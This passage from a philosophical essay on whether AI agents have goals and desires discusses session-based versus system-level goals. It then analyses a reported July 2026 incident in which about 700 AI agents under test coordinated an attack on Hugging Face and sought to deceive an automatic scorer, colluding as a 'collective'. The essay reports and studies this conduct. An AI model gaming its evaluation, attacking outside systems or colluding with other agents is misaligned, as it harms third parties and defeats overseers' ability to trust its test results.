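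A particular goal is better attributed to a single running conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might be a separate agent, so that one trying to win at chess has no interest in the poetry another is writing. A character in a conversation is distinct from the conversation itself. If a user asks for a story about a pirate, the pirate's desire for treasure is fictional, and the conversation that produces the story isn't trying to find any.

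None of these is quite right for the billing agent. Its goal stays in its notes after the earlier text is gone, so the goal can last longer than a conversation. If the company replaced the language model overnight, the new one could read the notes and continue the repair. The desire, if there is one, therefore seems to belong to the whole system of model, program and notes. The argument about Smallville supports this, since the goals there are in the file and the language model uses them to make plans.

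### A motive for an attack

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concludes that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, not stealing the answers.

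METR attributed the attack to the agents' goal of passing rather than to a desire for the answers alone. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, so wanting only those would have given them little reason to attack. But they believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained an answer and fail them for using the wrong method. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included this check. The false belief, together with the goal of passing, explains why the agents kept looking for a way to deceive the scorer even though they could already produce the answers.

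Evidence can count against such an explanation. In the forum post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, the writer recalls thinking that the agents wanted the answers, then dropping that idea after learning that they already had them. Different motives also predict different behavior. Agents that want the answers should stop investigating once they have them, whereas agents that want to understand the scorer should continue.

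The agents learned about the scorer only as a means to passing, and even the goal of passing doesn't explain everything they did. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform what they called the "collective". Agents that had already seen an answer sometimes thought they had spoiled their chances and so had less to lose, but that doesn't explain why they helped the others. Explaining that requires another goal, such as the success of the group, or a tendency to do what other agents asked.

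METR's evidence was what the agents did and wrote, including their written reasoning. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, as readers on LessWrong noted, so they couldn't change what it believed about the scorer and see whether it still joined the attack. Their explanation didn't require the agents to feel anything. Someone who accepts Shanahan's comparison could say that the agents were playing the part of hackers, but she would still have to explain what the agents did next by saying what those hackers wanted and believed.

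List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a system has free will if it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, has more than one course of action open to it, and controls what it does. By control, he means that the system's beliefs and desires make the difference to its actions. To decide whether an AI system meets these conditions, he asks whether our best explanation of its behaviour treats it as meeting them. He doesn't try to settle whether any present system has free will.

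Free will in this sense can't be independent evidence of desire, because it already includes having desires or similar states. But List's condition on control is a useful test of whether a supposed desire explains anything. The rankings in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment fail this test for writing quality, because models showed no detectable difference in how well they wrote for something they had ranked high or low. Applying the test to the agents that attacked Hugging Face means asking whether they would still have attacked if they had known that the answers they already had were enough to pass. If METR is right about their motive, most would have had no reason to.
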